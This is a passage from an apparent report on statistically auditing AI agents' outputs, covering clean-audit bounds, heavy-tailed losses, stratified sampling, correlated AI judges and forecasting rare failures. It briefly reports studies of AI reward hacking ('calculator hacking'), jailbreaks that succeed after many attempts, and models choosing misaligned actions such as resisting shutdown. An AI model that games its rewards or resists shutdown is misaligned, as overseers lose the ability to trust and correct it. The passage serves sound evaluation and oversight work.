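Most audits for rare defects will find nothing, so the organisation needs to know what a clean result is worth. If a share $p$ of outputs is defective and reviewers recognise every defect, the chance that $n$ random audits find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest defect rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result:

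$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

After 1,000 clean audits, the upper 95% bound on the defect rate is 0.3%, so a million outputs could still contain 3,000 defective ones. If $d$ is one half, the bound doubles to 0.6%, or 6,000 defective outputs. A higher confidence level also raises the bound. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) calculates that 1,000 ballots without an error would give 99% confidence that the error rate is below 0.46%, and that a single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 0.66%.

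The real rate may be far below this upper bound. An agent that makes one serious mistake per 5,000 outputs will usually have a clean record after 1,000 outputs, as will an agent that never makes one.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when an organisation selects it from many. If a company gives agents more freedom after 1,000 clean outputs, much as Adams and colleagues describe at Meta, about five in every 100 agents that fail in 0.3% of outputs will qualify by chance.

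When a clinical trial has found no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to AI outputs. If 1,000 outputs lead to no reported problems in 60 days, that is much weaker evidence of safety than a full review of each output that finds no problems. Both kinds of evidence apply only to the system that produced the outputs, so a new model has to be assessed separately.

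Auditing ten whole batches of 100 outputs may be convenient, but it gives less information than auditing 1,000 outputs picked independently, because outputs from one batch tend to share the same faults. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction for animals from the same herd, which divides the sample size by $1 + (b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number sampled from each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 outputs in batches of 100 give about as much information as 168 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to roughly 1.8%.

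### Why the bound leaves out severity

The rule of three counts every defect equally, whether it costs $10 or $10 million. With a bound of 0.3% on the defect rate, the expected loss per output is at most $30 if the average defect costs $10,000, and at most $30,000 if it costs $10 million. A clean audit can't help the organisation choose between these figures, because it contains no defects and so no data on what they cost.

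The tail exponent matters as much here as it does for review thresholds. With the same Pareto distribution of losses, starting at $1,000, a defect rate of 0.3% means an expected loss of $9 per output when $\alpha$ is 1.5 and $63 when it is 1.05.

Finding defects only partly solves this, because when a reviewer catches a defect in time, the loss it would have caused never happens and the reviewer has to estimate it. But someone who knows exactly what is wrong can usually estimate the loss more accurately than the original risk score did.

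### Estimating a defect rate and estimating a mean loss

If 10,000 audits find 100 defects, the estimated defect rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. The estimate is stable because each audit counts as either 0 or 1, so no single result can change the rate by more than 0.01 percentage points. No such limit applies to the estimated mean loss. If one of the defects would have cost $100 million, it alone adds $10,000 to the average loss per output.

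When losses have a finite variance, the typical error of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many audits. Heavier tails slow this down. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, uses *stable distributions*, which are the shapes that sums of many infinite-variance losses approach. For these, the typical error of a sum of $n$ losses grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. Dividing by $n$ gives the error of the average:

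$$\text{error} \propto n^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

To halve the error, the organisation has to multiply its number of audits by $2^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$.

| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Audits needed to halve the error | Audits needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.3 | 20 times | About 22,000 times |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 1 million times |
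| 1.1 | About 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

Estimates from small samples can be worse than the table suggests, because sums of Pareto losses approach a stable distribution slowly. Taleb measured how quickly the error shrinks over the first 100 Pareto losses. At $\alpha = 1.5$, that rate implies that halving the error takes 13 times as much data, instead of 8. A ceiling on losses brings this back down to 4 times, but only once the sample is large enough to include several losses near the ceiling.

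Averaging methods designed to resist extreme values don't avoid the problem. The *median of means*, for example, splits the losses into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so that one extreme loss can distort only one group. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026) describes estimators with the smallest error that anyone can guarantee at very high confidence, for distributions where the average of the absolute deviations raised to the power $\alpha$ has a known limit. That error still shrinks only as $n^{1/\alpha-1}$. Such methods make very large errors less likely, but halving the error at $\alpha = 1.1$ still takes about 2,000 times as much data. The median of means also tends to be too low for losses like these, because most groups will contain no extreme loss.

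### The 2018 case for searching instead of sampling

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind made an early version of this argument about AI systems in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They imagine a company that considers one crash by its self-driving car bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and the company would have to test it for at least that distance to be reasonably confident that it does. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without a crash.

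They also argue that limiting the error in the average loss could take $10^{16}$ times as many trips as it would if crashes were no worse than ordinary driving errors. This figure comes from a worst-case formula that uses the largest possible loss but does not account for how rarely it occurs. If a crash causes a loss equal to the value of 100 million trips and happens once in 100 million trips, then 100 million test trips would bring the standard error down to the value of one trip. That is still impractical, but it is 100 million times less than $10^{16}$.

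They instead searched where the agent was most likely to fail. A fully trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained a predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. The predictor rated thousands of starting conditions, and they tested the agent on the one it rated most dangerous. They repeated this with new starting conditions until the agent failed.

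They tried the method on a simulated racing car and a simulated human figure that had to stay standing. For the typical car agent, random testing took about 1,000 runs to find a crash, and the search took 5. For the typical standing agent, random testing took about 110,000 runs to find a fall, and the search took 33. When the methods were compared agent by agent, the median gain was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the standing figure. Even including the time needed to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the figure.

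The gains were smaller for estimating the failure rate, because a good estimate has to cover every way the agent fails, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. The estimation method tested dangerous starting conditions more often and then weighted the results to correct for this oversampling. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, it needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car (a 14-fold gain), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the standing figure (34-fold).

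The method relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may steer the tests away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone. A crash or fall in a simulator is also visible immediately, while a latent defect in an AI system's code may produce no visible failure during the test. Their experiments counted every failure equally, so the faster estimates were of failure rates, not mean losses.

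### Choosing the number of audits

Election laws often set a fixed percentage to audit. California, for example, has required counties to recount a random 1% of precincts by hand since 1965. Stark (2008), in *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, accepts this as a reasonable check for gross errors but says that no flat percentage short of 100% gives high confidence in every contest. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that the chance of finding an error depends on how many batches of ballots contain one.

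An organisation that audits AI outputs should therefore start from the defect rate $p$ that it wants to rule out. With 95% confidence and no defects found, the number of audits it needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{3}{p\,d}$$

Ruling out a defect rate of 0.1% takes about 6,000 clean audits when reviewers recognise half of the defects. More precisely, it takes about 5,200 audits for 10,000 outputs and 5,980 for a million, so the audit fraction falls from 52% to 0.6% while the number of audits rises by only about 15%. Auditing a customary 1% would give 100 audits in the smaller case, which is far too few, and 10,000 in the larger one, which is more than needed.

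The defect rate an organisation has to rule out depends on how much loss it can accept. If it accepts an expected loss of $5 per unread output and the average defect costs $10,000, it has to rule out a rate of 0.05%, which takes 12,000 audits at $d = 0.5$. If the average defect costs $1 million, it needs 1.2 million audits. Few organisations could do that many, and one that can't must limit the damage another way. When costs are heavy-tailed, their average is itself uncertain, so it is safer to use a deliberately high figure or a known cap.

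Veterinary authorities face a similar decision when they certify that a region is free of a cattle disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes standards that specify how confident an authority must be, instead of how many animals it must test. The authority chooses the lowest infection rate it wants to be able to detect and allows for tests that miss infected animals. These correspond to $p$ and $d$ for AI outputs.

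Stark also has a rule for audits that find errors. The auditor starts by assuming the election result is wrong and keeps counting until the sample makes that implausible or every ballot has been counted. An organisation could likewise assume its defect rate is too high and keep auditing until the results show otherwise. At a target rate of 0.1% and $d = 0.5$, finding one defect would raise the number of audits needed from about 6,000 to about 9,500. The organisation could spread these audits over a year if the AI system and the work stayed the same, but it would have to restart the count if the model were updated halfway through.

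## What is gained by checking outputs that look routine

The benefit of auditing routine outputs comes mainly from what the organisation learns. Suppose an organisation lets 990,000 unflagged outputs through in a year and audits a random 1% of them, or 9,900, at $30 each. The auditors find ten defects that would have cost $10,000 each, so the audit costs $297,000 and directly prevents $100,000 of losses. But ten defects in a 1% sample suggest that there are about 1,000 in all. If four of the ten come from one faulty instruction to an agent, correcting it and searching for its effects could deal with about 400 defects, which would otherwise cost about $4 million.

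### Measuring what the score misses

Suppose the same organisation also flags 10,000 outputs a year. Reviewers check all of them and find 1,000 defects. They check only one in 100 of the rest and find ten, which suggests about 1,000 defects there too. The score would then miss about half of all defects, even though 99% of the defects found were in flagged outputs. Because the estimate for unflagged outputs relies on just ten defects, the 95% interval for the share missed runs from about a third to two thirds. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise defects equally well in both groups.

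This correction is *inverse probability weighting*. If output $i$ has inclusion probability $\pi_i$ and the quantity of interest is $y_i$, such as 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise, the estimated average over all $N$ outputs is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

*TS-Neyman* (2026) credits this estimator to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). Over repeated samples it is correct on average, however bad the risk score is, as long as the organisation knows every output's chance of being audited and none is zero. If a company exempts a trusted agent from audits, reweighting other agents' outputs cannot make up for the missing audits. Very small chances are also a problem, because an output with a one in 10,000 chance of being audited counts 10,000 times if selected, so a single defect can greatly change the estimate.

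Random audits also supply training data chosen independently of the score, which avoids much of the selective labels problem. Reviewers see outputs that would otherwise have gone unread, and they can label a defect before it does harm. For example, counting inputs could have exposed the defect that led to the CrowdStrike crash nearly five months before it happened.

### Estimating kinds of defect that nobody has seen

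An audit can even give an estimate of how often outputs contain kinds of defect that it hasn't found. Alan Turing worked out the method while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Good later forgot the simple argument that Turing had given for it. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next output contains a new kind of defect is

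$$\frac{s}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs audited and $s$ is the number of kinds of defect that turned up exactly once.

Suppose that four of the ten defects in the example come from the faulty instruction, three come from a mishandled time zone, and the other three are each unlike any other. Then $s$ is 3. If someone shuffled the 9,900 audits and read them in order, the last one would reveal a new kind of defect only if it contained one of those three, which has a chance of 3 in 9,900, or 0.03%. The next unaudited output has almost the same chance of containing a new kind of defect, so about 300 of the 980,100 unaudited outputs contain defects of kinds that nobody has seen.

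*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the same ratio for deciding when to release software after beta testing. The ratio is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the mean estimate was 8.1% and the true figure was 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57% of samples.

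An organisation that recalculates the estimate after every audit also risks stopping its audits during a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that stays valid however often the organisation checks it. For each possible rate $u$, an imaginary gambler bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than $u$. The gambler wins a little when an output contains no new kind of failure and loses more when it does. For 95% confidence, the method rules out $u$ once the gambler has 20 times the original stake.

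One study sorted the failures in recorded sessions of coding agents into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have contained a new kind of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this figure had fallen below 10%, so even a weak guarantee about unknown failures can need a lot of testing.

Ordinary conversations are a good place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took a uniform random sample of ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that this would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release, a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it. When the rate of a type of disallowed content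 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

The method did much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Audits of live outputs avoid that source of error, but they can find a failure only after the model is in use.

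### Dividing audits between flagged and unflagged outputs

Auditing 1% of unflagged outputs is a simple rule, but it may not be the best use of the auditors' time. To estimate the average loss per output as precisely as possible, an organisation can divide its outputs into groups by risk score, called *strata*, and audit each group at a different rate. The classic rule, which *TS-Neyman* traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1934, is to give each group audits in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

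$$n_h = n \times \frac{N_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_j N_j\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of audits, $N_h$ is the number of outputs in group $h$, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of their losses.

Suppose that losses have a standard deviation of $1,000 among the 990,000 unflagged outputs and $20,000 among the 10,000 flagged ones. Multiplying each group's size by its standard deviation in thousands of dollars gives 990,000 and 200,000, so 83% of the audits should go to unflagged outputs. With 10,000 audits, that is about 8,320 unflagged outputs and 1,680 flagged ones. Flagged outputs have already had an ordinary review, but a full audit also measures what that review missed.

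A flagged output is 20 times as likely to be audited as an unflagged one, which looks routine. Most audits still go to unflagged outputs, because there are 99 times as many of them. If the organisation sampled both groups at the same rate, it would need about 35,000 audits to get an equally precise estimate.

The gain is smaller when the groups are more alike. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a version of the rule cut the mean squared error of a model's estimated test score by about 16% compared with uniform sampling. Dividing the tests equally between groups, or in proportion to their size, cut the error by about 9%.

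### Why it is safer to audit for defects than for losses

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviation of each group, which is hard to know when losses have a heavy tail. If one of the 990,000 unflagged outputs will cost $10 million, that output alone raises the group's standard deviation from 1 to about 10, and the share of audits the group should get from 83% to 98%. But 8,320 audits have less than a 1% chance of including that output, so the auditors would almost certainly still believe that the standard deviation was 1.

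If the variance is infinite, there is no finite standard deviation to estimate, and the figure calculated from a sample keeps growing as the sample does. At a tail exponent of 1.2, it typically grows tenfold each time the sample grows a thousandfold. A group that the organisation has audited heavily will therefore look more variable simply because its sample is larger, and the formula will allocate even more audits to it.

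Counting defects avoids this. If a share $p$ of a group's outputs is defective, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is never more than one half. Suppose the organisation estimates that 0.1% of unflagged outputs and 10% of flagged ones are defective. Neyman's rule then assigns 91% of the audits to unflagged outputs. If the true rate among unflagged outputs is half or twice that estimate, the right share is 88% or 94%, so an error of this size changes the allocation only slightly.

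The organisation still has to work out how much harm the defects might cause, but it can do that separately, with stress scenarios or a cap on losses. Sampling alone can't provide that estimate if harm has no limit because, as Li and colleagues point out, an event too rare to appear in any sample could cause any amount of harm.

Small pilot samples can make the formula's results wrong even when auditors count defects. If 0.1% of unflagged outputs are defective, a pilot sample of ten will contain no defects 99% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the group gets no more audits. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding half an error to the count and one output to the sample size, so ten clean outputs give an estimated error rate of 4.5%.

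Using the score to estimate how much outputs vary is also risky. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a case in which automatic scores close to 1 implied that a group of outputs hardly varied, so its quota was cut from 25 human labels to five. The group was still a substantial source of uncertainty. The same mistake is easy to make with unflagged outputs, because nearly all of them are scored as safe. An organisation should therefore set a minimum audit fraction that the formula can't override.

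### Random and targeted audits at the US tax agency

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run random audits alongside targeted ones. Its operational audits focus on returns that probably understate the tax due. Its National Research Program takes a random sample of returns, grouped by features such as income and tax credits claimed, and audits them almost line by line.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the agency uses the research audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to find new kinds of noncompliance. It also uses them to train the risk score that helps select operational audits. It leaves the operational audits out of the training data, so the score isn't based only on returns that it helped select.

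Research audits take examiners away from collecting tax and burden many people who have done nothing wrong. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the IRS cut the sample from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 4,000. Only 1,500 of these now come from a random sample of all taxpayers, for which AI models group returns partly by how much each might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance. The other 2,500 are returns that the models identify as likely to produce a large tax change.

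Other things being equal, estimates from 1,500 returns have about three times the standard error of estimates from 14,200. The IRS expects to learn more about high earners, but the number of sampled returns claiming one major credit for low earners has fallen from over 2,500 a year to under 500. The agency's examination and collection staff has since fallen from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

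Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate unpaid tax. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population of taxpayers. Each method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns every year, and the results became available a year later. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, can automatically select some of the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It groups the rest by predicted underpayment and samples riskier groups more often, but gives every return some chance of selection. To estimate the average underpayment, it weights each sampled return by the inverse of its chance of selection.

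| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
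| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found over three times as much unpaid tax as random audits. It found less than the purely targeted method, but the difference was within the margin of error. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but a single estimate could be far off. Its typical error, which combines bias and standard deviation, was about 25% even at the steadier setting, compared with 19% for the purely targeted method and just under 10% for the mixture in the second row. The mixture's estimate came from a model fitted to all its audits.

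The most accurate method in this test was biased. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, where law or policy calls for unbiased figures. A company has more freedom to use biased estimates, but it needs a random sample to tell how biased its model is.

Tax is an easier case than AI outputs in one respect, because an examiner who finds an error can calculate the tax due, while a reviewer who finds a latent defect has to guess the loss. But tax examiners also miss a lot. GAO reports that the estimate of tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals is $145 billion before a statistical adjustment for undetected noncompliance and $278 billion after it. If the adjustment is right, examiners found only about half of the lost tax.

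### Ranking reviews by the harm they can prevent

When reviewers have little time, an organisation has to choose between reviewing outputs to learn from them and reviewing outputs to prevent harm now. Two papers from September 2026 test ways to use that time better.

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by how much harm a review could prevent, much as the decision rule for review thresholds does. Their formula multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by how much the error matters, then divides by the cost of the review. They built a test of 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, with half the answers deliberately wrong.

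If reviewers have time to check 20% of the answers, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong ones unread. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unread, and the new ranking left 60.0%. Under the new ranking, the reviewed answers included about 102 wrong ones that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 43 under the risk ranking. After corrections, 71.6% of the wrong answers remained under the new ranking and 88.1% under the risk ranking. The new ranking also did better when reviewers had time to check 5%, 10% or 40% of the answers.

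It did so by concentrating on easy corrections, selecting for review 93% of the answers with wrong numbers and none of those that overstated the scope of a finding. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, it left a share unreviewed that was about 12 percentage points higher than under the risk ranking. Because they assigned the severity and ease of correction of each type of error themselves, the test doesn't show how much harm real reviewers would prevent.

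An organisation that followed such a ranking strictly would learn nothing about overstated findings, including whether they had become more common or whether reviewers had got better at correcting them. If it reserved some reviews for a random sample of outputs, it would have some chance of finding any kind of error.

### Testing prompts again after a clean result

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), the other September paper, is about where to look again after a first check finds nothing. Its experiments ran two small language models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, five times per prompt and then another 150 times in a separate test. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs, but a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150.

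Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 7.50% of the time in five runs and 7.54% in the longer test. But 790 of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five runs failed at least once in the longer test. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 such prompts did the same. Five runs were enough to estimate how often the models failed, but not to find out which prompts could make them fail.

Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a model on the five-run results to rank the prompts with clean records. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, while a random tenth would be expected to contain 10%. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well. But the top tenth missed about 75% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 81% for Gemma, so an organisation using such a ranking would still need to test some of the other prompts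 at random.

Some of the hidden failures may not be real. An AI judge labelled the answers, and it agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200. If the judge mislabelled one safe answer in 1,000 as unsafe, 14% of prompts that produced only safe answers would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs.

### Auditing old outputs again

An audit that finds no problem can go out of date when a new trigger appears. The FFmpeg mistake became a vulnerability in 2010, so an auditor could reasonably have passed it in 2005 but might have caught it in 2011. An organisation should therefore keep its audited outputs with their scores, inclusion probabilities and results, and re-audit some of them when other systems start to rely on them or the inputs they receive change.

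When an incident reveals a new trigger, the organisation can search all its old outputs for the same weakness. After Google's outage, for example, engineers could look for other code that fails on blank fields. A fresh random audit is more useful for finding weaknesses nobody has thought of yet.

Outputs are also worth rechecking when better reviewers become available, because the recheck can show how many defects the earlier reviewers missed. Suppose that auditors found 30 defects in 10,000 outputs, and a better reviewer then finds three more in a random 1,000 of the outputs that passed. That suggests the auditors missed about 30 defects in all, and so recognised about half. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three defects, but it uses real defects, unlike a test with planted faults. The organisation can also correct the labels of those outputs before it next trains its score.

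The calculation leaves out defects that both reviewers miss, so the second reviewer should have different skills. In an IRS trial, two groups of examiners independently reviewed the same tax returns of people with incomes above $30 million. GAO reports that, in the initial results, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the examiners who normally do the research audits did. If the usual examiners never find a certain kind of problem, the agency's estimate of what they overlook will omit it too. The problems had not been confirmed as underpayments, and GAO gives no figures for how often the groups differed.

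### Could AI reviewers check everything?

For catching defects, having an AI reviewer read every output works better than having people audit a sample. If an AI review costs 10 cents, checking all 990,000 unflagged outputs costs $99,000, a third as much as the 1% human audit. If the reviewer finds even half of the 1,000 defects, it prevents far more harm than the human audit does directly.

The case for using AI reviewers is weaker when the aim is to find out what they miss, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Three reviewers that each recognised 60% of defects would together find 94% if their mistakes were independent, but fewer if they shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60%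 of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given it themselves.

Newer models also tend to err on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong on 0.6% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so the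 second judge avoids only about two fifths of the first one's mistakes.

Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a group of six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

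These studies tested answers to questions and judgements of quality, so the figures may differ for defects in code. Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the reference answers, which would make every good judge appear wrong. But agreement between AI reviewers doesn't prove that an output is safe, and more AI reviews can't reveal a defect that all the reviewers overlook.

A random human audit can measure what the AI reviewers miss. Suppose that an AI reviewer reads all 990,000 outputs and reports 800 defects. People then audit a random 1% without seeing its verdicts. They find six defects that it missed and two false alarms. Each of these stands for 100 outputs, so the corrected total is

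$$800 + 100 \times (6 - 2) = 1{,}200$$

Li and colleagues use the same kind of correction in a version of their bound on unseen failures. This version needed 896 carefully checked labels on average instead of 3,045, although another AI model supplied those labels in their test. It also needed more agent sessions, 8,943 instead of 3,045. This version suits an organisation whose agents already produce nearly a million outputs a year, because the organisation has plenty of sessions and few people to check them.

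## Forecasting rare failures from near-failures

An audit records each output as defective or sound, so 1,000 clean results look the same whether every output was far from failing or several came close. Measuring how close each output came to failing would give more information. Engineers use this kind of measurement to choose the height of a flood wall, extrapolating from the highest river levels of past years even if none of those reached the top. If AI failures have a similar scale, an organisation could forecast the worst ones before any has happened. The usual absence of failures from an affordable random sample would then matter much less.

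### How close a prompt comes to causing a failure

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can get a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it sampled its words and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes how a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, may fail thousands of times in testing and still work once people have tried it a million times.

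Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to make forecasts. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model's reply contains a particular bad output.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ but has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.
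3. Take the ten highest scores and work out what share of prompts scores at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. Then fit a straight line, $\log(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

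Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test prompts is one in a million, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the scores in between lie on a straight line.

| Share of prompts | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
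| 1 in 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of seeing the bad output. But the line forecasts that the worst of a million prompts will produce it about once in 340 tries.

The same line gives the chance that the bad output appears at least once in the whole deployment. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce the output. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

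The straight line is justified by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three shapes. If they follow the one called the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this shape, but they can't prove that a language model's scores will have it, so the method has to be judged by how well it works in tests.

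### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

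The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

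To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues consider this a weakness, since a model can reveal the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 replies per prompt and searched them for a keyword that indicated a failure. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This task was easier, though, because it involved at most 10,000 prompts and failures common enough to appear within a few hundred replies.

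They also forecast how often Claude would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, across 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

When failures are common enough to appear in a sample, counting them is simpler. Williams and colleagues had unreleased models respond to real ChatGPT conversations to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and reported that their forecasts were usually off by a factor of two to five. When the count is zero, elicitation probabilities can still distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure.

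### What the straight line assumes

The forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight from the test set to the scale of deployment. If the scores level off among rarer prompts, the forecast will be too high, and if they climb faster, it will be too low.

The test set also has to contain the kinds of prompt that will be most dangerous in deployment. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 has an unusual style that makes the model give the bad output half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. The line in the example would still forecast a highest probability of 1 in 2,400, which is about 1,200 times too low.

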